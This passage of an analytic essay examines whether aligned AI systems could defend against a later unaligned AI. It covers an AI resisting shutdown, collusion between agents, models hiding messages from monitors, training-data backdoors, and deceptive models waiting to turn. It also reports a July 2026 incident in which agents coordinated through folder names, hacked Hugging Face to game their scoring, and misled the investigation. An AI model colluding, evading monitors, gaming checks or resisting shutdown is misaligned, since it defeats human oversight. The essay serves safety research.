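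Christiano replied that Dai had misunderstood the kind of wish he meant. The user would tell the AI to make money and keep them in control of it, or simply to gain influence they could use later, rather than to start a car company because car companies are profitable. The AI would then be free to gather resources as cleverly as any rival.

Dai still objected, pointing out that Christiano had earlier described AIs that help with much narrower tasks, such as arranging an appointment or fixing a bug. He suspected that the argument used a narrow meaning of "preferences" to show that the AI was safe and a broad one to show that it was competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow AIs were only a step in training, and that the system people used would learn from a smarter AI that knew as much as any unaligned AI about which resources were valuable. He used "the user's preferences" to mean what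 the user would want after careful thought, not whatever the user happened to say.

This seems to answer the objection about competitiveness, but it raises one about control. Dai asked what would happen if the AI concluded that its user, after careful thought, would want it to keep running. It might then resist being switched off. Christiano accepted that an AI could follow its user's considered preferences without always letting people correct it, and thought it might be wise to require that it always let them. That requirement would bring back some of the tax, because the AI would have to let people switch it off even when that was a mistake.

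Dai's best example was chess. A person playing against a superhuman AI can see that the AI is getting the better position, but can only stop it by handing every decision to their own AI that plays to win. The tournament in Jerusalem supports him. Strong players who chose their own moves lost most of their games to an engine that had given up a rook. If they had let an equally good engine play for them, they would almost certainly have won with the extra rook. People with far more resources than a newcomer could still lose if they insisted on making every decision themselves.

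But people could keep control without making every move themselves. They could set the aims, forbid certain actions and keep the power to stop the AI, while leaving most of the planning to it. A government might let its AI block intruders at once but insist on approving any missile launch. Its caution would then put it at a disadvantage mainly where a mistake couldn't be undone, and a newcomer that knew this would have a reason to attack where the incumbents' AI still needed human approval.

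## Cooperation among aligned systems with rival principals

Even a government that lets its AI respond to an attack at once can defend only what it controls. If an unaligned newcomer runs on computers in a hostile country, stopping it requires that country's help. Premise 6 requires the incumbents to act together, but they would serve competing companies and states that spy on one another, and an aligned AI takes on its principal's conflicts as well as its aims. An AI that faithfully serves the Chinese army and one that faithfully serves the American army are opponents because each is aligned with its own side. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each AI with its own user isn't enough to prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge.

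### Why each defender holds back

Stopping a later unaligned AI is a public good because it benefits everyone, including people who haven't paid for it. If Japan shuts down a rogue AI, Brazil is safer too. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser tried to explain why the larger members of NATO bore so much of its cost. In 1964 the United States spent about 9% of its national income on defence, and Luxembourg less than 2%. They argued that each member pays the full price of its own extra soldiers but gets only part of the benefit, so it buys fewer than the whole alliance would want. A large country has more to protect and keeps paying after the small ones have stopped.

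In a simple example, five principals will each lose 10 units of resources if a newcomer succeeds, which it will if nobody acts. Contributing to a joint defence takes 4 units and cuts the chance of the loss by 20 percentage points for all five. A contributor therefore spends 4 units to save itself an expected 0.2 × 10 = 2, while the group as a whole saves 5 × 2 = 10. If all five contributed, each would spend 4 to avoid losing 10. But each is 2 units better off holding back, whatever the others do, so nobody contributes and everyone loses 10.

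Olson and Zeckhauser proposed sharing the cost of each addition to the defence. If the five principals split every contribution equally, each would pay 0.8 and gain 2, so all of them would want more contributions. One principal with a lot to lose could also solve part of the problem alone. With 25 at stake, it would gain 5 from its own contribution, more than the full cost of 4, so it would contribute even if the others did nothing.

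The example makes the problem look worse than it would be if everyone believed the danger was real. Contributing is worthwhile for anyone with more than 20 at stake, and a principal facing death would surely value its loss above that. But the gain also depends on how likely an attack seems. With 100 at stake and only a 10% chance that a newcomer ever attacks, contributing is worth 2 again. Holding back is therefore probably most tempting in the quiet years, when defenders should be replacing transformers and fitting air filters, and least tempting once an attack has begun.

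Contributions to defence don't always simply add up. One country's vaccine could protect the world, but a single country that neglects the security of its data centres leaves a later unaligned AI computers to run on, however much the others spend. When one weak country can put everyone at risk, the richest incumbents may do best by paying for the defences of the most careless. Rich governments have often paid for vaccination in poor countries partly for this reason.

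### Telling a rogue from a rival's weapon

States may refuse to cooperate even when cooperation would leave each better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each expects to gain 40 on average from war, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 40. Fearon argued that rational leaders fail to reach such bargains mainly because they have secrets and reasons to lie about them, or because neither side can trust the other to keep the bargain later.

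Secrets would get in the way of a joint defence too. Suppose an unknown AI breaks into American power stations from computers in China, and the Chinese government says the AI escaped from a laboratory and offers to help. It would say this whether the AI had escaped or was a weapon, so American officials who saw a 30% chance of a deliberate attack before the denial should still see a 30% chance after it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who raised the same problem in November 2026. He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack.

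The owner of the system may not know what happened, either. OpenAI needed about a week to work out that its own agents had probably carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon noted that when a military system fails, its operators may not be able to tell an enemy's hacking from a fault of their own. He thought this might make war slightly less likely, because nobody could be confident that a complicated attack would work. If the attacker is a newcomer, though, the doubt helps it, because it can keep working while two governments argue about whose it is.

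A denial would be more credible if the government also did something a guilty government wouldn't do, such as opening the data centre to inspectors. But an innocent government might also refuse, since inspectors could learn its military secrets.

Trust is harder still, because the tools of a joint defence are also useful for attacking allies. Governments might have to let one another's AIs into their networks or exchange lists of unrepaired security flaws. Each could then attack the others more easily once the unaligned AI was defeated, and no court could enforce a promise not to.

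The campaign against smallpox illustrates how far cooperation between enemies can go, and where it stops. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed that the world eradicate the disease and donated over a billion doses of vaccine to a programme that an American directed. The programme succeeded. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists were producing the virus as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme. Eradication made that weapon more dangerous, because most countries then stopped vaccinating.

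Fearon's chapter also suggests why betrayal might matter less than this implies. He doubts that AGI will let any country safely invade a nuclear-armed one. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, yet it can't overthrow the North Korean government without risking its own cities. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that helped its rivals against an unaligned newcomer would risk its secrets and some of its money, but probably not its independence. Most states have no nuclear weapons and would have more to fear. Fearon thought the United States and China could have a common interest in keeping AGI-enabled weapons from terrorists, although the technology's peaceful uses would make an agreement extremely difficult. He had no considered view about AIs that threaten people on their own account, but an unaligned newcomer would be much the same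 kind of common enemy.

### Promises that machines could check

AI might reduce both problems, because software can be inspected in ways that a government can't. Hammond and colleagues point out that a human inspector who sees a secret can't reliably forget it, but an AI can be built to erase what it has read. Two governments could jointly write an inspector that searches a suspect data centre, reports only whether the attacking system ran there, and then deletes itself. Cryptographers have also developed ways to prove a fact about some data without revealing the rest. Both governments would still need to trust the machine the inspector runs on, and someone would have to check that the suspect had declared all its data centres.

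Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, suggests in the same collection as Fearon that inspectors could check the list by accounting for computing power. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, and few companies make the most advanced ones. If a country has 100,000 such chips and can show what 97,000 of them did last month, the unexplained remainder limits how large a secret project could be. Brundage thinks this is feasible for the most advanced systems but not for the many smaller ones. A newcomer built by a careless group would probably be among the smaller ones, and a covert weapon might be too. This accounting could show that a rival isn't secretly training an enormous system, but it wouldn't identify who launched a small attack.

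Rival principals can also cooperate without an enforcer if they act through computer programs that can read one another before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) considers games in which each player submits such a program. In the example with five principals, all of them could submit the same short program, which contributes if the other four programs are identical to it and otherwise holds back. Each principal then loses only 4. If one principal submits a program that never contributes, the other four programs hold back too, and that principal loses 10. Cheating therefore leaves a principal worse off, even if the principals meet only once and cannot punish anyone afterwards.

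Tennenholtz's programs fail to cooperate if the players word the same rule slightly differently. Later researchers solved this with programs that look for a mathematical proof that the others will cooperate, so the wording doesn't matter. But those programs are tiny. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can tell by reading them what it will do in a crisis. Hammond and colleagues report that cooperation through reading code has yet to find practical applications.

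Running a copy of the other side's AI on test cases might work better, since it doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's weights. But a government would have to give its rival a copy of the AI that defends it, and the rival could search that copy for weaknesses. The rival would also need some assurance that the copy matched the AI in use. I expect states to accept this for narrow systems, such as one that only disconnects infected machines, long before they accept it for anything that plans a war.

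### Failed bargains and automatic threats

More capable AIs won't necessarily cooperate better. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment that tested 15 language models as agents sharing a fishing lake, a pasture, or a limit on industrial pollution. Even the best model avoided using up the resource only 54% of the time. In another experiment, agents ran eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested showed some tendency to escalate conflicts, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available.

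These models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what current models would do. The argument about incentives should hold up for longer. A buyer can have good reason to hide how much he would pay, and Hammond and colleagues expect the same incentive to make bargains fail however clever the bargainers are.

AIs that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. People pay a ransomware gang more readily if they are sure that it will restore their files, and an AI that controlled weapons could bind itself to attack unless a rival met some complicated demand. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were killed or cut off. Automatic responses can go wrong even when nobody wants a fight. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people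 on board, after its operators had a minute to stop it but trusted the system.

The danger for the incumbents is that a newcomer learns the rule for retaliation. If it knows that one state's AI will automatically disconnect another state's banks after a certain kind of intrusion, it can trigger the disconnection just by forging that intrusion.

### Cooperation that leaves people out

Yudkowsky worries that advanced AIs will cooperate very well, but only with one another. He argued in *AGI Ruin* that people can't take part in agreements that depend on reasoning about a superintelligence's code, because they can't do that reasoning reliably. If the world contained humanity and twenty superintelligences with different goals, he thought the natural outcome would be for the superintelligences to cooperate with each other and not with humanity. Tennenholtz's programs show how that might happen,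 since they decide whether to cooperate by reading the other party's source code, and people have no source code to read.

Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences have goals of their own, whereas the argument about incumbents assumes that each AI represents a person. People could then take part in agreements through their AIs, as clients do through lawyers. This answers his objection only to the extent that premise 1 holds. If ten of the twenty systems merely seemed aligned, the ability to make secure agreements would let them find one another and act together before anyone noticed.

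Even faithful AIs could make deals that hurt everyone except their principals. German petrol stations began widely using pricing algorithms in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found the stations' margins rose by 28% in places with only two competitors. The results strongly suggest that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high together, possibly without being told to. A defensive alliance might similarly benefit its members while excluding poorer countries.

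An obvious precaution is to make the AIs communicate in plain language that people can read. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which one model tried to hide a message inside innocent text while an equally capable model watched for it. GPT-2 never succeeded, but GPT-4, released four years later, succeeded 26% of the time. Models did considerably better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Two incumbents built by the same company would share a great deal of it, so people would probably learn more by having a quite different AI watch them. Many existing safety methods rely on one AI checking another, but Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of how well these methods withstand collusion.

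### Buying off or dividing the defenders

A newcomer may be able to break up an alliance instead of defeating it. In the example, the five principals who use Tennenholtz's program each lose 4, and a deserter loses 10. A newcomer can therefore bribe one of them to desert by offering it anything worth more than 6. The other four programs then hold back as well, and all five principals lose 10 instead of 4. Their combined loss rises by 30, not counting the bribe.

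Because a strict rule makes the alliance easy to break, the principals could choose a more forgiving program, which contributes as long as at least three others do. If one deserts, the remaining four still have an 80% chance of stopping the newcomer. Each of them contributes 4 and loses another 2 on average, and this total of 6 is much better than losing 10. But the deserter saves 4 by not contributing and loses only 2 on average, so it would leave even without a bribe.

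Punishing only the deserter avoids this. A fine of more than 2 would make staying worthwhile, and a larger fine raises the bribe a newcomer has to offer. Brundage lists penalties that states could use against those who break AI safety rules, including tariffs, visa bans, and cutting off the supply of advanced chips. Such penalties work best if the members agree on them in advance and can prove that someone has deserted.

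A government might side with a rogue AI, since governments have helped dangerous newcomers before when it hurt a rival. In April 1917 Germany let Lenin travel across its territory to Russia, hoping he would weaken a country it was fighting. He took power that autumn, and Russia left the war in March 1918. A state losing a war might accept an unfamiliar AI's help with the same short-term reasoning. It might also not know what was helping it, since the AI could pose as a software supplier or an ally's intelligence service.

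The newcomer would face Fearon's problem of trust. It would have little reason to keep its promises once it was strong enough to break them, as Cortés broke his to the Tlaxcalans, and a good AI adviser would warn its principal of this before the principal accepted an offer. So I think a newcomer would usually do better to set the incumbents against one another than to recruit one of them openly. It might not need to lie to do this. If one state's defensive AI had been spying on an ally, showing the ally the evidence could damage the alliance more than any forgery.

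### Cooperation in 2026

AI companies have cooperated most on information they lose little by sharing. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats, flaws and dangerous abilities. Telling rivals about a hacker's method helps everybody, but a company that admits its own AI has escaped can lose customers and face investigation. Companies are therefore most tempted to hide the incidents that others most need to know about.

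On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. These measures might make a signatory's AI less likely to go rogue, but they don't cover how the companies would respond together to someone else's rogue AI.

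Days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) puts the two governments' announcements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "SI" and the Chinese one uses "AI". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

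The Shenzhen meeting produced no major breakthrough on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the talks included a pledge of greater cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, on the same day, Trump rejected global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

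Bessent announced afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to always keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included this. If both armies keep to the agreement, a newcomer would find it harder to start a war by deceiving only machines. Officials on both sides would also have to approve any joint military response, perhaps within hours.

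Of these measures, the incident channel comes closest to what the incumbents would need against a newcomer. Investment fund founder Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether the two governments had defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end. Either government could use the channel to issue a false denial, so it doesn't solve the problem of telling a rogue AI from one a government is using as a weapon. Shared testing methods could help more, because technicians on both sides would know how to examine the same captured system and could compare results.

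Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so verifying a treaty would require inspecting a rival's economy as well as its military. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel whose members make military AI easy to recognise, for instance with special hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would join to keep access to government contracts and lucrative markets. The marks wouldn't identify a newcomer, because covert weapons would lack them too, but the cartel would already have members, inspectors and penalties when a newcomer appeared.

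## Shared weaknesses among similar AI systems

Even if the incumbents cooperate, they can still all fail at once, so Premise 6 also requires that no single flaw disables or corrupts most of them. Aligned AI systems will probably have a great deal in common, so they could form a monoculture, a population of systems so alike that one flaw can bring down all of them. Suppose the incumbents hold 99% of the world's computing power, including 80% of the world's total that runs models with the same flaw. A newcomer that starts with 1% and uses the flaw to take over those models then has 81%, against opponents with 19%.

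### How AI systems come to be alike

Similar AI systems share weaknesses mainly because they are copied from the same model. Training a capable model costs far more than running it, so anyone who needs another one will usually copy an existing one. A hospital's drug-ordering AI and an army's supply planner may be the same model with different instructions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls such copying the status quo for groups of AI agents, because making the agents different costs money and loses the convenience of a standard product.

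Buyers can each make a sensible choice and still produce a bad outcome overall. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a shared scoring rule may look best to every decision-maker, yet the mistakes they make together can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that even rivals would build similar systems. Most organisations would buy or license the first advanced AI. A state that insisted on its own would copy the first builder's method as closely as it could, since a failed training run is very expensive. Developers would also use each AI to help build the next, so the first system's alignment, good or bad, would tend to carry over to its successors.

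Competing AI models today train on much the same public web pages, and some train on the output of other companies' models. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), they also have similar designs and learn from human ratings in similar ways. The paper compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data, which makes the figures less reliable. Still, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models will fail at different times. It recommends measuring their independence directly, and again after every update.

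### Why large numbers mislead

If five AI systems watch a network and each independently misses 10% of attacks, all five will miss the same attack with probability 0.1^5, or once in 100,000 attacks. If 5% of attacks instead exploit a flaw that all five share, they will all miss at least one attack in 20, which is 5,000 times as often. Adding five more systems with the same flaw would hardly change that figure. Testing each system separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each could miss 10% of attacks with or without the shared flaw.

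Real models seem to be somewhere between these two cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. This is a disadvantage for the incumbents, whose models would presumably be among the most accurate and so more likely to share errors.

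Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. Some of the overlap is legitimate, since a poor applicant should do badly everywhere. Twenty AI guards could similarly all miss the same attack.

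*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a fair objection to such studies. Two unrelated models will both pass easy questions and fail hard ones, so how much excess agreement a researcher finds depends on what they count as independent. The objection matters less for defence than for explaining the agreement, because an attack that is hard for every system to stop can get through whether or not the systems have a common origin.

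Comparing models two at a time can also underestimate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to how often pairs fail together predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen cases are few, and some of those problems may have faulty official answers, but Chen also proved that the average correlation between pairs cannot determine how often all the models fail together.

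Voting therefore helps less than it would if models failed independently. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually agreed with one another, so they outvoted it. On 224 programming problems, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting brought less than half the improvement that independence would predict. Copies of one model had the most similar failures, and mixtures of different models did better. In another experiment, cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a majority vote among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. This threefold improvement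 is useful but far smaller than the thousandfold gains that independent failures would seem to allow.

### One supplier, many victims

Shared weaknesses have been a problem in ordinary software for decades. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software and infected most of the vulnerable computers, about 75,000, within ten minutes. That September, Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security experts warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers a monoculture. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry.

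Governments didn't adopt the limit, Windows stayed dominant on personal computers, and no attack has since brought down a whole society. Microsoft put much more effort into security and began installing fixes automatically, which probably made its monoculture safer than the warning implied. The largest failure of this kind so far was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, while computers running other operating systems kept working. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand. Hospitals postponed operations, and the airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

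The 8.5 million machines that crashed after CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 were fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers, so limiting any one product to 50% of computers would not have prevented the failure. It did so much damage because many of CrowdStrike's customers were airlines, banks and hospitals, and because security software needs deep access to the computer it protects. An AI that guards power stations would need similar access. Even if it ran on a tiny share of the world's computers, it could be the system a later unaligned AI would most want to disable.

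### Systems that mislead one another

A corrupted system that keeps running is harder to notice than a crash. It can give its allies false reports, which may differ from one ally to the next. Computer scientists call such a system Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger even though some of them are traitors. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses a definition in which the unreliable agent may be hostile or merely mistaken, and the other agents can't tell which.

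A group generally needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f traitors. In a group of n, the traitors may stay silent, so an honest member has to act after hearing from only n − f members. But the silent ones may be honest members with slow connections, and f of those who answered may be traitors. That leaves only n − 2f honest answers, which must outnumber the f false ones, so n must be greater than 3f. Four systems can therefore withstand one traitor, and 100 can withstand 33. The requirement is looser if messages always arrive on time and carry signatures that nobody can forge.

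The theorem doesn't cover how many traitors to expect. A group of ten AI systems can withstand three traitors. If each system has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that four or more are corrupt is about one in 1,000. If all ten are copies of one model with a 5% chance of a corrupting flaw, the chance that all ten are corrupt is one in 20. To be safe against a flaw in any one model, fewer than a third of the members can use the same model, so the group needs at least four unrelated models. A rule like Geer's, which allows each product up to half, would not be enough.

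*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the classical guarantees assume a fixed, known number of traitors, whereas a malicious message can pass from one AI agent to the next and corrupt more of the group as it works. Language models also give varying answers to the same question, which makes traitors harder to recognise by their behaviour.

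Groups of AI agents have sometimes tolerated more malicious members than the classical limit allows. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports experiments in which groups still did well on school mathematics problems when six of their seven members were malicious. This is probably because an honest agent can check a sum for itself and ignore the others. It can't check another country's report of a missile launch that way, so it has to rely on what the other systems claim to have seen.

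### Flaws that spread through training

A model can also acquire a flaw from another model without anyone noticing. In a 2025 experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student was sometimes much more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect did not appear between models that had begun training from different random starting points, which suggested that it required the same one.

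*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that a student model can pick up its teacher's preference without sharing the teacher's origin, but that a common origin makes a great difference. The experiments used small models and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When the teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students liked the chosen animal more than any control student did, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting points and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students exceeded every control student, and the typical increase was less than one point.

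Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of adding a small set of adjustments, and that it often disappeared when the standing instructions changed after training. Tang and colleagues saw it even with full retraining. The effect may also pass on traits more harmful than a preference for cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports passing on a tendency to hack and a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular signal triggers), though the result depended heavily on the exact set-up. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a misaligned teacher pushed an aligned student towards misalignment, and filtering out suspicious samples didn't prevent it. These are laboratory results, mostly with small models. They are most relevant when a company trains a model further on the output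 of another version of the same model, because the two then have a common origin.

An outsider could plant a flaw in a model through its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and added documents to the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a certain phrase. Without the phrase, the models behaved normally. One hundred such documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

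Anyone can publish 250 web pages, and several companies might collect the same ones. A later unaligned AI, or the people behind it, could plant a backdoor this way years in advance. But making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it help an attacker, and companies train their models further before releasing them. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used posts in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. After training to follow instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, kept under 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoning also changes with a model's size and stage of training,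 so 250 may not be the right number for today's leading models, which are far larger than any of these.

### If the incumbents were never aligned

The shared flaw could be in the incumbents' alignment. Suppose that every copy of a widely used model behaves well under normal conditions but would turn against people if it could do so safely. Years of good service would be little evidence against this, because the model would never have had a safe opportunity to turn. People would have handed over more control each year because of that record. Premises 1 and 6 would then fail together, and the attacker would have the incumbents' resources from the start. If there is a 10% chance of this, no amount of defence against newcomers can raise the probability of safety above 90%.

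Hubinger thought advanced AI systems would probably be similar enough that either nearly all would be aligned or nearly none would, so aligned and misaligned AI were unlikely to exist side by side. If he was right, a long contest between aligned incumbents and a strong unaligned rival is improbable, and the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the first system is aligned. He also feared that similar deceptive systems would give no warning, since they could all wait for the best moment and then act at once. One reader disagreed, expecting alignment to depend on the further training that companies give a model for each task, which varies a lot. The reader also thought some misaligned systems would be incompetent enough to get caught. Hubinger answered that once a model is capable enough to do every task, further training mostly points it at the right task and does little to change its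 goals.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence so far of what copies do when they find one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 of the agents' records and over 70,000 of their messages and files. Roughly a third of the exercises were impossible to solve in the required way. Agents given these exercises looked for ways to cheat, and one discovered that it could leave messages in the folder names of a software store they all used.

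About 1,200 agents used this message board. They assigned one another work, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results would help the others. About 700 later broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the exercises were scored. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their "peers". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a copy of the report posted on LessWrong, includes the reasoning of one agent that judged the attack malicious and took no part.

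Most of the agents had the same training and the same problem, and they made the same choice without needing to negotiate or build up trust, as rival states would. But the incident is weaker evidence about a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test by fooling a scorer that, as far as the investigators could tell, didn't exist. OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in some situations, which may explain part of the behaviour. Most of the agents it launched never found the message board, so nobody knows how many would have joined.

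The investigation itself relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, because the records were too long for people to read. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Kim and colleagues had similarly found, on a smaller scale, that a model grading another tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from its own company.

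The Hugging Face attack was one of many cases in which AI agents misbehaved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot", and possibly the last. The attack supports Hubinger's critic, because the copies acted together and people still found out early enough for OpenAI to pause some of its training. However, a model that was waiting to attack later would give no such warning and would not appear among METR's 44 incidents.

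### The case for similar systems

Similarity also has advantages. When all copies share a flaw, one repair can fix all of them, whereas the owners of a hundred different systems would have to find and repair a hundred different flaws. This is a large benefit because many organisations are slow to install repairs. Similar systems may also find it easier to cooperate, as Hubinger expected. Simple programs that contribute only when they meet an identical copy illustrate this. One reader warned him against taking the idea too far, since people are built alike and still fight.

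Diversity can make a defence weaker. Suppose that five power stations each use an AI guard, and any guard design has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If all five use the same design, there is a 5% chance that a newcomer can break into all of them and a 95% chance that it can break into none. If they use five unrelated designs, the chance that it can break into at least one rises to about 23%, but the chance that it can break into all five falls to about one in three million. Using the same design is better if losing one station would be a catastrophe, while using different designs is better if the country can cope as long as some stations survive. Using different designs also leaves testers less time to check each one, and some designs will be worse than the best one.

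Losing everything at once is usually a greater danger than small losses when a newcomer is trying to rule or destroy the world, so the incumbents should accept some extra small losses to avoid it. They don't need different systems everywhere. Variety is probably easiest to add in checking, by having a model from another developer, trained on different data, review what the main model does.

They could also avoid updating every copy at the same time. After its 2024 failure, CrowdStrike began sending updates to a few computers first. Its faulty update crashed machines immediately, so a short trial would have exposed it. But releasing a security fix slowly gives attackers longer to exploit the flaw on the remaining computers. A trial of a few hours would also miss a flaw that stays hidden until someone gives the right signal. To protect against that kind of flaw, some of the incumbents would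 have to keep running an older, unrelated model for years, even though a better one was available.

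## Comparisons with ecology and immunity

Incumbents might also keep newcomers out simply because they arrived first, an effect biologists have long studied. An established forest leaves little light for new seedlings, and the bacteria in a healthy gut starve many of the germs people swallow. Unlike historians, biologists can often repeat these contests with a different species arriving first.

A priority effect is an outcome that depends on which species arrived first. In a 2015 review, the ecologist Tadashi Fukami distinguished two mechanisms. Early species may take resources, such as light or sugar, leaving little for later species. They may also alter the environment, as bog mosses do when they make the water around them too acidic for most other plants. A review of gut bacteria, *Microbiome ecology and antibiotic treatment failure*, uses much the same two categories.

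Aligned AI could hold off later unaligned AI by using up the available chips and electricity, and by helping change banks, networks and laws so that an unidentified AI can hardly rent a computer. But altering the environment sometimes helps latecomers. Alder trees add nitrogen to poor soil, and taller trees then grow up and shade them out. Factories that run without human workers could help a later unaligned AI in the same way.

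### When a rare species can invade

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed the standard model of two competing species in the 1920s and 1930s. Let N1 be the number of residents and N2 the number of invaders. Alone, the residents would level off at K1 and the invaders at K2. The number r2 is how fast the invaders multiply when they have plenty of everything. Finally, a21 is the harm one resident does to the invaders, compared with the harm one invader does to its own kind. If a21 is 1.6, each resident holds the invaders back as much as 1.6 extra invaders would. The invaders' numbers then change at the rate

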